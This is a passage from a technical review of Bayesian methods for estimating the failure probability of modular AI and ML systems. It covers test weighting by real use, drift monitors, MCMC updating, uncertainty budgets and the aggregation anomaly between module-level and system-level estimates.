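
*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2023) extends the method to tests with failures. A few failures can help, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out the extreme case, and confidence can then approach certainty as successes accumulate. Each additional failure requires more testing, and consecutive failures require even more. If the system may have no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling to zero. For an assessor who is initially 70% confident that there are no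 faults and gives positive dependence a 5% probability, it levels off at about 0.93.

Every module in the running example has passed some tests and failed others, which rules out the extreme case but not milder clustering. The assessor needs the order of the results to look for milder clustering, so the team should record that order instead of only "3 of 60".

### When the test mix differs from real use

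Even independent, perfectly graded tests can mislead if their mix of demands differs from the mix in real use. For the case where no test has failed, Bishop and Povyakalo divide each demand class's share of real use by its share of the tests. The upper confidence bound on the probability of failure grows by a factor approximately equal to the largest of these ratios.

In one example, 3,000 tests over five classes support a 95% upper bound of 0.001 on the probability of failure, but one class received only six of those tests. If that class made up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, its share of demands would be 51 times its share of tests, and the exact bound would be 0.040. Another 300 tests of that class would have reduced the bound to 0.0022.

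Benchmarks are especially prone to this problem because their authors seldom choose questions to match a particular product's users. If results are available for each type of question, the assessor can estimate a failure probability for each type and weight it by that type's share of real use. HIP-LLM, the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, does this at two levels, dividing a model's tasks into domains, such as coding, and then into subdomains, such as data-science coding.

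Some subdomains will have few tests, so HIP-LLM lets subdomains in the same domain inform each other, which statisticians call partial pooling. If the domain's average failure probability is μ and the pooling strength is ν, a subdomain with f failures in n tests gets the estimate

(f + μν) / (n + ν)

With μ = 0.05 and ν = 50, 2 failures in 10 tests give an estimate of 0.075, close to the domain average, while 200 failures in 1,000 give 0.193. HIP-LLM treats μ and ν as unknown and infers them from the results across the domain's subdomains. This links the assessor's beliefs about the subdomains, but not the failures themselves.

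### Sets of priors

HIP-LLM also lets the assessor give ranges for the parameters of the prior instead of exact values. The program calculates a posterior for many priors within those ranges and reports the lowest and highest results as an envelope. In the running example, suppose the assessor accepts any prior from Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5, to Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 0.05:

| Module | Tests | Lowest posterior mean | Highest posterior mean |
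|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 400 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Generator | 60 | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| Checker | 40 | 0.083 | 0.119 |

The checker has the fewest tests and the second-widest range. These ranges cover only disagreement about the prior, and each posterior still has its own spread around the mean.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models and four benchmarks, two for coding and two for reading comprehension. GPT-4o correctly answered 91% of the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ but only 55% of the high-school reading questions in RACE-H. Raising the weight of RACE-H from 10% to 90% would increase GPT-4o's failure probability on reading tasks from about 0.13 to 0.41. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change would increase its failure probability only from 0.11 to 0.15.

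In simulations with a true success probability of 0.586, 100 to 1,000 tests per subdomain and the correct usage weights, the posterior medians ranged from 0.574 to 0.582. These were slightly below the true value, but the 90% interval included it. A simple Beta model with uniform priors gave a median of 0.578, so the more complex model was not clearly more accurate. The large-sample results must contain an error, because two of the reported ranges of medians lie entirely below their 90% intervals. The benchmark results are a good reason to weight tests by real use. The envelope is useful because it shows how much the prior matters.

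Tasks in agentic workflows aren't independent, so the researchers call for models that represent the dependence. As a first step, they suggest treating a whole multi-turn interaction as one test and using hidden states to link the sessions. Their own experiment with memory doesn't model the dependence. They asked 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session, then represented the effect of memory by raising the assumed accuracy from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945. That moves the envelope but doesn't reduce the effective number of tests.

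### Evidence kept by module and situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, also divide evidence by type of demand, but they keep each module's evidence separate and don't model the whole system. In their example, automated driving, they divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and assume that a module's failure probability is roughly constant within each one. Each module has a contract that combines beliefs about the current situation with the probability that the module behaves correctly in it.

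The contracts use subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For pass-or-fail results, such an opinion is another way of writing a Beta distribution. After n tests, the uncertainty is 2/(n + 2), so it shrinks with more tests.

The situation a result came from is sometimes uncertain. If the probability of fog was 0.2 when a failure occurred, CUBICS adds 0.2 of a failure to the count for fog and 0.8 to the count for clear weather. This simple method departs from Bayes' rule, because a failure is itself evidence of fog if the module fails more often in fog. With failure probabilities of 0.75 in fog and 0.35 in clear weather, Bayes' rule would assign 0.35 of the failure to fog. The simpler method therefore makes the failure rates in fog and clear weather look more alike than they are.

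Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations with known failure rates. The situation was always certain, and the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles. They then applied the method to YOLOv12, an object detector, on a set of driving images. The results for detecting people were:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
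| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled rate doesn't show how badly the detector does in fog. When Herd and colleagues weighted the separate estimates by how often each situation occurred, they got the same average as the pooled estimate, 0.653, but about 21 times the uncertainty. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times as large. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with few tests and from not knowing exactly how common each situation is.

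Even this may be too little for fog, because several of the 22 people could appear in the same image and share its visibility. Changing the prior's mean from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate for fog from 0.217 to 0.283, while the estimate for clear days stays at 0.650. Defining situations more narrowly would make such gaps more common.

Herd and colleagues offer CUBICS as an alternative to a system-wide Bayesian network. They argue that a network with all the relevant dependencies is very hard to build and maintain, and that a single statistical model of the whole system is fragile. They also say that industrial safety cases don't normally have or need complete statistical evidence for a system, and that engineers combine numbers for selected components with qualitative arguments for the rest.

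The objection is serious for learned modules, whose dependencies are mostly unknown. But CUBICS doesn't yet provide another way to estimate a system's failure probability. Herd and colleagues tested it on a single module and left combining several modules' contracts to future work. Whoever combines them will have to decide whether the modules fail independently within each situation, just as an assessor drawing a network must. The two approaches can also be used together, with the situation as a common parent of several modules in a network and the CUBICS counts filling in their probability tables.

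### The probability that this run has failed

The failure probability over future demands is different from the probability that one particular answer is wrong. Suppose the product in the running example marks 5% of its answers as low-confidence, and 15% of those are wrong. If the overall failure probability is 0.0135, about 0.6% of the unmarked answers must be wrong. Users can use the marks to decide which answers to check, but the marks don't change the overall rate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that methods for measuring uncertainty about individual prompts don't capture uncertainty about reliability in operation.

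A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. These probabilities are an unreliable source for both numbers because they describe an answer's wording rather than whether it is correct. A correct answer may have many possible wordings that split the probability, and a common misconception may get a high probability because it appears often in the training data. Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities. If an answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, their product is 0.13, whether or not the answer is right.

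A team can calibrate such a score by running the system on questions with known answers, grouping the results by score and counting the failures in each group. If 12 of the 80 answers in the lowest group are wrong, a new answer in that group has a failure probability of about 0.15, whatever its raw score. This estimate holds only while the model, the prompt and the mix of questions stay similar. A calibrated score isn't necessarily useful. If 1.35% of a system's answers are wrong, giving every answer a failure probability of 0.0135 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

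The assessor can estimate the overall failure probability by averaging the calibrated probabilities over a sample of real questions. This estimate can correct for a change in how many questions fall into each group. But nobody has checked the system's answers to these questions, so the assessor shouldn't count them as additional tests.

### Drift alarms

A drift monitor checks whether incoming data still resemble the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects a monitor called SafeML to a Bayesian network for a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together. An image classifier reads the speed-limit signs. SafeML measures how much the colours of each image differ from those of training images for the predicted sign, and uses resampling to test whether the difference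 could be due to chance. The network takes the resulting yes-or-no flag as evidence, along with the predicted sign, the speed and the distance between vehicles.

In a case where speed and distance were both acceptable, the probability of the most critical state was 0.54 with the flag and 0.04 without it. The flag therefore has a strong influence in the network, but this doesn't show that the influence is the right size. The researchers mainly tested misclassified images, so their results don't give a false-alarm rate. Two of the eight flagged cases they list were correct predictions, and they report that SafeML occasionally missed a failure.

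To enter a monitor's flag as evidence in a failure network, the assessor needs to know how often the monitor flags failures and how often it flags questions without one. Suppose it flags 60% of the questions on which the generator fails and 5% of the others. A flag then raises the probability that the generator has failed on that question from 0.065 to 0.45. If the monitor flagged 20% of the questions without a failure, a flag would raise the probability only to 0.17.

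If flags become more frequent, the operational profile has probably changed, and the old test counts may no longer represent real use. It is safer to give those counts less weight until the team has tested recent questions. Halving the retriever's counts, for example, would leave its estimated failure probability near 0.05 but raise the standard deviation from 0.011 to 0.016. The assessor shouldn't enter the extra flags as failures, because unfamiliar questions aren't necessarily harder.

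## Updating the system estimate when modules are tested unevenly

Once every test result has a likelihood, the assessor can combine them all in one calculation. The assessor starts with a single prior over all the modules' failure probabilities and multiplies it by the likelihoods of each module's own tests and any end-to-end tests. For the end-to-end tests, the structure function expresses the system's failure probability in terms of the modules'. Rescaling the product gives a joint posterior for all the modules, which also determines the posterior for the system.

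### Adding end-to-end tests

Let r, g and c be the failure probabilities of the retriever, the generator and the checker in the running example. With uniform priors, the posterior after the module tests is proportional to

r²⁰(1 − r)³⁸⁰ × g³(1 − g)⁵⁷ × c⁴(1 − c)³⁶

The system fails with probability s = (r + g − rg) × c. Suppose the team now runs the complete product on 100 new questions, and one wrong answer reaches the user. The likelihood of that result is proportional to s(1 − s)⁹⁹, so the assessor multiplies the expression above by this factor. The mean of s falls from 0.0135 to 0.0125, and its standard deviation falls from 0.0069 to 0.0056. The checker's estimated miss rate falls from 0.119 to 0.114.

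Wilson and Fronczyk (2016), in *Bayesian Reliability*, write out the same kind of product for three components in series. The components failed 2 of 10, 2 of 9 and 1 of 4 tests, and the complete system failed 2 of 12. The component tests alone suggest that the system works 47% of the time, but the tests of the complete system suggest 83%.

The end-to-end runs must be separate from the module tests, or the same failure will count twice. Yang, Wang and colleagues show in *Reliability analysis of a complex system with hybrid structures* that module and system readings from the same test need a different likelihood from readings from separate tests. For example, suppose the log of a failed run shows that the retriever missed the passage. The probability of this run is r × c, because after a retriever failure the system fails whenever the checker misses the error. Multiplying r by s would count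 the retriever's failure twice.

If the logs record whether every module worked on every run, the assessor only has to count. According to *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013), each probability in a network can be updated separately if the prior beliefs about the probabilities are independent and every node is observed in every case. In the method Bartram and Mahadevan (2010) describe in *Bayesian Reliability Prognosis for Systems with Heterogeneous Information*, the assessor finds the row of each node's probability table that matches the parents' states, adds one to that row's trials, and adds one to its failures if the node's event occurred. Their example, a car that won't start, used 20,000 complete observations.

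Ordinary runs of the question-answering product don't meet the second condition. Testers can't tell from a correct draft whether the checker would have passed a wrong one, and when the retriever misses the right passage, they can't see how the generator would have handled it. To get the missing results, they would have to rerun the generator with the right passage and give the checker a draft with a planted error.

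Many runs only partly reveal which modules failed. Wilson and colleagues describe system tests at Los Alamos that showed some components had worked, some had failed, and at least one of a third group had failed. The likelihood of such a test is the product of the probability that the first group all worked, the probability that the second group all failed, and one minus the probability that the third group all worked. A wrong draft with no known cause puts the retriever and the generator in the third group, with the factor 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g). Because this factor contains both r and g, the posterior is no longer a separate Beta distribution for each module, and the simple formula for updating counts no longer applies.

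### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Instead of solving for such a posterior exactly, assessors usually draw a large sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Wilson and colleagues use a version called Metropolis, which changes one failure probability at a time:

1. Start from any plausible values, such as r = 0.05, g = 0.06 and c = 0.12.
2. Propose a small random change to one of them, such as raising c to 0.15.
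3. Divide the posterior density at the new values by the density at the old ones. With the 100 complete runs above, the module tests contribute a factor of 0.70 and the complete runs a factor of 0.91, so the ratio is 0.63.
4. If the ratio is above 1, move to the new values. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, here 0.63, and stay put the rest of the time.
5. Do the same for the other two probabilities, then record the current values, even if they haven't changed.
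6. Repeat thousands of times, discard the early records, and calculate s from each of the others.

The chain visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, so the mean and standard deviation of the recorded values of s estimate the posterior mean and standard deviation of s. The method uses only ratios, so the assessor does not have to calculate the constant that normalizes the posterior. Successive values are similar, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent draws. Running several chains from different starting points helps reveal whether one is stuck.

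Botts recommends a simpler method for small problems. The assessor draws r, g and c from their Beta posteriors, calculates s, simulates 100 complete runs with that failure probability, and keeps the draw only if exactly one run fails. The kept draws are an exact sample from the posterior. In the running example, about 32% would be kept. The share falls as the counts grow, and much faster if several kinds of end-to-end result have to match at once.

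### Which estimates a result changes

The retriever has ten times as many tests as the checker, but those tests don't make the checker's miss rate any more certain. In the product above, r and c appear in separate factors, so another 400 retriever tests would leave the posterior for c unchanged.

When estimates share a parent, test results for one also change the others. Tunctürk and colleagues use the partial pooling described earlier to link an agent's estimates for different types of demand in this way. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar model for a Los Alamos supercomputer made of 48 linked computers, where a job finishes only if all of them keep working. Each computer has its own failure parameters, drawn from distributions common to all 48. One computer failed considerably more often than the rest, and it differed from them in structure and use. An assessor should therefore check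 that modules are alike before giving them a common parent.

End-to-end results also link the modules' estimates. Suppose the team has done only the module tests, and then a single complete run delivers a wrong answer with no record of the cause. The checker must have missed an error, so its estimate rises from 0.119 to 0.140. Either the generator or the retriever could have caused the error. The generator's estimate rises from 0.065 to 0.073, but the retriever's rises only from 0.052 to 0.053 because it rests on 400 tests. An unexplained failure therefore tends to raise a module's estimate more if the module has had few tests, even if it worked correctly on that run.

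### Test order and new versions

The order in which test results arrive doesn't affect the posterior while the system stays the same, because the product of the likelihoods is the same in any order. If the generator failed 4 of 20 further tests, its posterior would be Beta(8, 74), with a mean of 0.098, whichever batch came first.

If the vendor replaced the generator's model between the two batches, only the newer batch describes the model in use. If the old model failed 3 of 60 tests and the new one failed 4 of 20, the new model's estimated mean failure probability is 0.227, and the system's failure probability is 0.032. If the batches came in the opposite order, the new model's mean is 0.065, and the system's failure probability is 0.0135.

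Discarding the old results may waste information. In an invented example about a bomb, Wilson and Fronczyk count 17 earlier tests as 7. If the assessor counted the generator's 60 old tests as 15, the estimated failure probability for the new model, which failed 4 of 20 tests, would have a mean of 0.155. The discount is a judgement about how similar the versions are, and a few tests can't settle it. A network can represent the same judgement by giving the old and new failure probabilities separate nodes with a common parent. Complete runs of the old version then remain useful evidence about the retriever and the checker.

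Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that evidence may no longer be valid after a change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, and call for retesting every affected part. That can include modules that haven't changed. For instance, a new generator may make subtler mistakes, so the miss rate of an unchanged checker could rise.

### Explaining away

Working backwards from a wrong draft, as before, the assessor calculates a 0.46 probability that the retriever failed. The same calculation for the generator gives 0.065/0.113, or 0.57. The two add up to more than 1 because both modules fail on about 3% of wrong drafts. If the log shows that the retriever worked, the generator must have failed. If it shows that the retriever missed the passage, that failure already accounts for the wrong draft, so the generator's probability of having failed returns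 to 0.065, an effect called explaining away.

People often reason this way without a network. Henrion and Druzdzei (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, asked people about a visitor who starts sneezing in a stranger's house, from either a cold or a cat allergy. Most said that paw prints on the furniture made a cold less likely, and that the sound of a small dog barking made it more likely again. People seldom used numbers, though, and a network is most useful when the size of the change matters.

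How far the probability falls depends on the table. If a retriever failure spoiled only 70% of drafts by itself, the generator's probability would fall to 0.090 instead of 0.065, because the known failure would be a less complete explanation. In general, learning that one of two independent causes occurred makes the other less likely only if

P(wrong | both) × P(wrong | neither) < P(wrong | first only) × P(wrong | second only)

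The inequality can also be reversed. Suppose a generator fails on 2% of ordinary questions, on 10% when only the prompt is too long or only a passage is missing, and on 90% when both problems occur. The left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.010, so after a wrong answer, learning that the prompt was too long makes a missing passage more likely.

The diagnosis also depends on how the arrows are drawn. For a wrong answer that reached the user, the five-node network gives the same 0.46 for the retriever and 0.57 for the generator. The network where the generator and the checker share a weak base model gives 0.29 and 0.75. An engineer using the first network would spend too much time looking for retriever faults.

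### The uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget shows how much each module contributes to the uncertainty in the system estimate. For each module, the assessor calculates how much the system estimate changes when that module's failure probability moves by one standard deviation. Squaring these changes and dividing by their sum gives each module's approximate share of the variance. Using only the original module tests, the shares are:

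| Module | Mean | Standard deviation | Resulting change in system estimate | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 0.052 | 0.011 | 0.0012 | 3% |
| Generator | 0.065 | 0.031 | 0.0035 | 27% |
| Checker | 0.119 | 0.049 | 0.0056 | 70% |

The checker accounts for most of the uncertainty in the system estimate, partly because it was tested only 40 times. Its miss rate also multiplies the failure rate of everything before it, so a 10% error in the miss rate causes a 10% error in the system estimate. A 10% error in the generator's failure rate changes the system estimate by only about 5%.

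The assessor can then work out what further tests would achieve. The standard deviation of the system estimate is now 0.0069, and the following table gives its typical value after 100 extra tests of one kind.

| 100 extra tests of | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Retriever | 0.0069 |
| Generator | 0.0063 |
| Complete product | 0.0059 |
| Checker | 0.0050 |

More retriever tests would barely reduce the standard deviation of the system estimate, since even perfect knowledge of the retriever would only lower it to 0.0068. If all 100 extra tests had to go to one module, the checker would be the best choice, but its first extra tests help more than later ones. Giving about 75 tests to the checker and the other 25 to the generator would lower the standard deviation to 0.0048.

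The budget is a guide to which modules to test, and these may not be the ones to repair. For example, halving the retriever's failure rate would reduce the system's failure probability from 0.0135 to 0.0106, even though testing the retriever further is nearly useless.

The best choice of tests also depends on what each test costs. For a system of two independent components in series, Wilson and colleagues find that component tests are best if a complete test costs at least as much as testing both components once. If a complete test costs the same as a test of either component, complete tests are best. For larger systems, they simulate the results of each possible test plan many times, update the posterior each time, and look for the plan that leaves the narrowest interval for the system. They compare plans by the width that each stays below in 90% of the simulations, rather than by average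 width, to guard against unlucky results.

### When the budget points to the wrong test

All of these calculations assume the network is correct. If an arrow is missing, the budget assigns no uncertainty to the missing dependence, and tests chosen using the budget may be unable to reveal it. In the running example, the budget favors testing the checker on more planted errors. Suppose the team tested so many that it knew the miss rate was exactly 0.119. The system estimate would stay at 0.0135, and its standard deviation would fall to 0.0037. If the generator and the checker share the weakness described earlier, the extra tests would have made the assessor more confident in an estimate that is more than two standard deviations below the true figure of 0.0218.

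Wilson and colleagues show how allowing for a wrong structure changes the choice of tests. Their example is a series system of two components, with these results:

| Tested | Successes / tests | 90% interval for reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 5 / 5 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Component 2 | 9 / 10 | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Complete system | 2 / 2 | 0.579 to 0.992 |

They add an unknown bias term β to the structure function:

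odds that the system works = e^β × odds that both components work

If β is zero, the system is a series of independent components, and if β is negative, the system is less reliable than such a series. The posterior 90% interval for β runs from −1.56 to 2.75, so the odds of success could be from about a fifth to 16 times those given by the series formula. Two complete tests provide very little evidence about whether the components work together as assumed.

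The next tests had a budget of 2,500 units. A complete test cost 30 units and a component test cost 1. With the bias term included, the best plan the search found was 83 complete tests and 10 tests of component 1, which used the whole budget. Under this plan, the width of the system's interval would fall from 0.413 to 0.160 or less in 90% of the simulations. Without the bias term, the best plan would have been to test only components.

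The intervals depend heavily on the prior, which Wilson and colleagues call diffuse. With a uniform prior, five successes in five tests would put the lower end of component 1's interval at about 0.61 instead of 0.83. The result about where to test is more useful here than the reliability figures, because it follows from how little anyone knew about β. A team that is unsure of its network should likewise use some of its tests for complete runs, even if the uncertainty budget favours testing a single module.

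A second example in the review has three components in series, with 20 lifetime tests of each and 10 of the complete system. The combined evidence left less uncertainty about the system than about any one component. But 20 more tests of the complete system would have improved the estimate more than the 60 component tests did.

### Selective testing

Teams with a limited test budget test some modules more than others, and they also like to test questions they expect to go wrong. Neither practice biases the estimate if the model includes the information used to choose the tests. For example, a team might give the checker extra tests because its first 40 went badly. The estimate needs no correction as long as those 40 results are kept in the posterior. Reporting only the later batch would leave out the bad results that prompted it.

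Uneven testing can bias the system estimate when the network omits the reason for the unevenness. Suppose the generator fails on 16.5% of long questions and 4% of short ones, and a fifth of real questions are long. Its overall failure probability is then 0.065. Because the team suspects long questions cause more failures, it tests 80 long questions and only 20 short ones, and sees about 14 failures. An assessor who enters this as 14 failures in 100 tests will estimate the generator's failure rate at about 0.14 and the system's at about 0.022. If the network includes a node for question length, the assessor can weight the failure rates for long and short questions by real use, which gives the correct 0.065 for the generator.

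The same rule applies to stress tests. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests where failures are more likely, such as by corrupting an agent's memory or making its tools fail, because random tests seldom reach those conditions. These tests measure how the system behaves under a given stress but not how often that stress occurs in use, so the assessor needs to add a node for the stress and estimate its frequency separately.

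Selection is hardest to correct when the failure itself influences what gets tested. If engineers review the answers that looked odd to them, adding a node for the question's topic or length won't remove the bias. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar problem with items manufactured in lots. Inspectors had first examined a convenient set of items and later a random sample, and nobody knew whether the first set contained too many items with the feature of interest or too few. The statisticians gave the selection bias its own parameter and estimated it from both sets together. The direction of the bias remained uncertain, but including the convenient set still made the overall estimate more precise. A team with hand-picked failures could do the same if it also graded a random sample of answers.

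## Why module-level and system-level updates can disagree

An assessor can enter a batch of complete runs as one result per run for the whole system or, if the logs allow it, as separate results for each module. The two methods seldom give the same system failure probability, even though a Bayesian network should be coherent, meaning that all its probabilities come from one joint distribution and change only by Bayes' rule.

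Philipson (2008), in *The "Bayesian Anomaly" and Its Practical Mitigation*, calls this mismatch a fundamental logical problem in estimating how often a series system fails. *Copula-Based Bayesian Reliability Analysis* (2021) reports that Philipson suggested restructuring the Bayesian procedure and that several other researchers disagreed. If the objection were right, a network's system-level estimate would depend on an arbitrary choice about where to enter the data.

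### One failure in ten tests

Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, reduces the problem to a small example. Two modules work in series. The complete system fails one of ten tests, and the records show that module 1 failed in that test while module 2 worked. The assessor knows nothing else about either module. Three calculations are possible:

| Uniform prior on | Evidence entered | Mean system failure probability |
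|---|---|---|
| each module | module 1 failed 1 of 10, module 2 failed 0 of 10 | 0.236 |
| the system | the system failed 1 of 10 | 0.167 |
| each module | the system failed 1 of 10 | 0.239 |

In the top row, the modules' posterior means are 2/12 and 1/12, so the system fails with probability 1 − (10/12)(11/12), or 0.236. In the middle row, the system's posterior mean is 2/12, or 0.167.

These two answers differ because the priors contradict each other. Two uniform module priors imply that an untested system fails on three demands in four, while a uniform system prior implies one in two. The two uniform priors in the top row also add two imagined failures, compared with one in the middle row. Further successes don't close the relative gap. With one failure in 100 tests, the answers would be 0.029 and 0.020. Guarro concludes that an assessor can't claim complete ignorance about both the modules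 and the system.

The bottom row avoids the contradiction by using the system prior that the module priors imply. Two uniform module priors give R, the probability that the system works, a density of −ln R, which is highest when R is near zero. Multiplying this density by the likelihood R⁹(1 − R) and rescaling gives a posterior with a mean failure probability of 0.239.

That still leaves a gap of 0.003 from the top row. Guarro attributes it to an approximation in the computation, but it remains when the calculation is exact. The system result alone doesn't rule out that both modules failed in the same test, which has a probability of 1/21. In that case the estimate should be 0.306, and otherwise it should be 0.236. Averaging the two gives

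(20/21) × 0.236 + (1/21) × 0.306 = 0.239

The module records show that only one module failed, so the 0.306 drops out of the average. Botts notes that practitioners often replace the implied system prior with a Beta distribution to simplify the update. This approximation can add its own error. Here, a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance would give 0.244.

In *Bayesian aggregation error?*, Johnson (2010) answered the call for restructuring by arguing that Bayesian models would be aberrant only if such differences did not exist. Johnson is right about the small gap, because the module records contain more information than the system result. The large gap does show an inconsistency, but in the assessor's priors rather than in Bayes' rule.

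Philipson contrasts the anomaly with classical inference, and the raw frequencies in Guarro's example do give 0.1 at both levels. But if each module had failed once, in different tests, the system's raw failure rate would be 0.20, while the series formula applied to the modules' rates would give 0.19. *Incorporating Component and System Test Data into the Same Assessment* points out a larger drawback of classical methods, which is that in all but trivial cases they can't combine component tests with system tests that don't show how the components performed.

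### Perfect aggregation

Reliability analysts say that perfect aggregation holds if the module-level and system-level analyses give the same posterior for the system. Azaiez (2009), in *Aggregation in Decision Problems*, gives the exact condition for a series in which each module is scored only if the previous one worked. For two modules, the priors on their probabilities of working must be Beta(c₁, d₁) and Beta(c₂, d₂), with

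c₁ = c₂ + d₂

In a Beta(c, d) prior, c and d act like counts of earlier successes and failures. The condition requires the second module's count of earlier tests, c + d, to equal the first module's count of earlier successes, as if both priors came from the same earlier batch of runs through the pipeline. Beta(1.5, 0.5) and Beta(1, 0.5) meet this condition and together imply a uniform system prior. With these priors, one failure in ten runs gives an estimated system failure probability of 0.167 under both module-level and system-level updating, whichever module failed.

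Few assessors would arrive at such priors by thinking about the modules, so Azaiez and Bier (1996), in *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems*, call perfect aggregation extremely unlikely.

The two updates can disagree because the probability of the module records depends on which modules cause the system's failures, as well as how often the system fails. Suppose the system in Guarro's example fails on 10% of demands. If module 1 causes all the failures, the recorded sequence of results has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 0.039. If module 2 causes them all, the sequence is impossible. To calculate the probability of the records given a 10% system failure rate, the assessor must average over these possibilities, using weights that come from the module priors. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the general rule that the effect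 of evidence on the probability of a group of possibilities depends on their prior probabilities within the group.

The difference can matter for a decision. In an example from Azaiez, a firm accepts a request only if four experts in turn approve it, which has the same structure as four modules in series. The firm accepted two of six requests. If it doesn't know which experts rejected the other four, the estimated probability that it will accept the next request is 22.4%. The estimate is 26.7% if the fourth expert rejected all four, and 19.1% if the third expert did. A firm that required a probability of at least 25% could reach a different decision after looking at each expert's record.

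The usual name for such differences, "aggregation error", is somewhat misleading, because the 22.4% is a correct average over what the individual records might show. Before paying someone to go through the module logs, a team can still use the range from 19.1% to 26.7% to see how much it could learn from them.

The two levels can agree even when the prior is poor. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, studied two redundant modules, where each demand has four possible outcomes: both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, or neither fails. The Dirichlet distribution, the standard convenient prior for four outcomes, always gives the same answer at both levels. With equal weight on the four outcomes, the mean probability of a double failure after r double failures in n demands is (r + 1)/(n + 4). The levels agree because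 this estimate does not depend on how often each module failed alone. For example, two checkers that each missed 30 of 100 errors, but never the same one, would get the same estimate, 0.0096, as two checkers that missed none.

With other priors, ignoring those results can make the estimate too high or too low. In one example, Littlewood and colleagues treated the modules' failure probabilities as known (0.001 and 0.0005) and supposed that the modules failed 10 and 5 times in 10,000 demands. If none of the failures coincided, the median estimate of the probability of a double failure was 0.00005 with the module results and 0.00007 without them. If five coincided, it was 0.00044 with them and 0.000375 without.

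### Setting priors from the bottom up or the top down

Uniform priors on the modules imply a low system reliability, which falls further with each module added in series. With ten modules, the prior mean reliability is 1 in 1,024. If all ten then work on each of 100 complete runs, the mean failure probability is 1/102 for each module but 0.094 for the system, even though no module has failed. A uniform prior on the system would have given 0.0098. In a redundant arrangement, the effect is reversed and more dangerous, because the priors make an untested system look reliable. Suppose an error gets through only if all ten checkers miss it. With independent uniform priors and no testing, their mean joint miss probability is 1 in 1,024.

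Narrower uniform priors also add information. Guarro discusses two numbers, one known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. Their product must lie between 0.06 and 0.20, and some critics of Bayesian methods argue that nothing more can be said. Independent uniform priors on the two numbers put about 70% of the probability in the middle half of that range. One way to avoid this extra precision is to use the sets of priors described earlier.

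If most of the knowledge is about modules, as in nuclear plants, it makes sense for the assessor to choose the module priors first and then simulate the system prior they imply. Wilson and Fronczyk likewise advise checking what a prior predicts. In the running example, a Beta(1, 19) prior on each module has a mean of 0.05 and implies a mean system failure probability of 0.0049, or about one wrong answer in 205. If the team's earlier products gave one wrong answer in 50, the assessor should reconsider the module priors or the assumption that modules fail independently.

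For space launches, Guarro considers it easier to work from the top down, starting with the whole vehicle. A failure probability between 0.01 and 0.10 per mission is a defensible prior for a typical medium or heavy US launch vehicle, but no comparable range exists for one of its check valves. Analysts who instead adjusted handbook component failure rates for the stress of launch have underestimated vehicles' failure probabilities, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

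Working from the top down, the assessor has to find module priors that combine to reproduce the system prior. Many sets of module priors do this, so the assessor needs a further assumption to choose among them. Guarro's *On the nature and practical handling of the Bayesian aggregation anomaly* describes a method from Guarro and Yau (2009) that gives two modules equal mean failure probabilities. Analysts of real launch vehicles have instead used the relative failure rates of the subsystems.

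*The negative log-gamma prior distribution for Bayesian assessment of system reliability* offers an exact method for series systems. The reliabilities of modules in series multiply, so their negative logarithms add. If each negative logarithm has a gamma distribution with the same scale, the sum also has a gamma distribution, and its shape parameter is the sum of the modules' shape parameters. The assessor can therefore start with the system's shape parameter and divide it among the modules, giving riskier modules a larger share. A uniform system prior has a shape parameter of 1. Dividing this equally among ten modules gives each a prior mean reliability of 0.933, compared with 0.5 under a uniform module prior.

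An assessor may have evidence at both levels, such as vendors' reports on the modules and the record of a similar product, but can't choose the module and system priors independently. One solution is to set the module priors from the vendors' reports and enter the product's record as end-to-end evidence, giving it less weight if the product was only partly similar. This works only if the vendors' reports don't already draw on the same record.

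### Counting the same run twice

Suppose one report lists the final results of Guarro's ten runs, another lists the module results from the same runs, and the assessor enters both as separate evidence. The mean system failure probability falls from 0.236 to 0.176, and its standard deviation falls from 0.115 to 0.078. The system looks more reliable and the estimate more precise, but only because counting the same runs twice gives the pessimistic priors less weight.

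Jackson and Mosleh (2012), in *Downwards inference*, call data overlapping if they come from the same system at the same time. They warn that using methods designed for separate data on overlapping data can lose information and lead to wrong conclusions. An example from Yang and colleagues shows how information gets lost. Two redundant components run until both have failed, with one sensor on component 1 and another on the system. If component 1 fails before the system does, component 2 must have failed when the system did, even though it has no sensor. An assessor who treats the two readings as coming from separate tests can't infer this, because in a separate test either component could have failed last.

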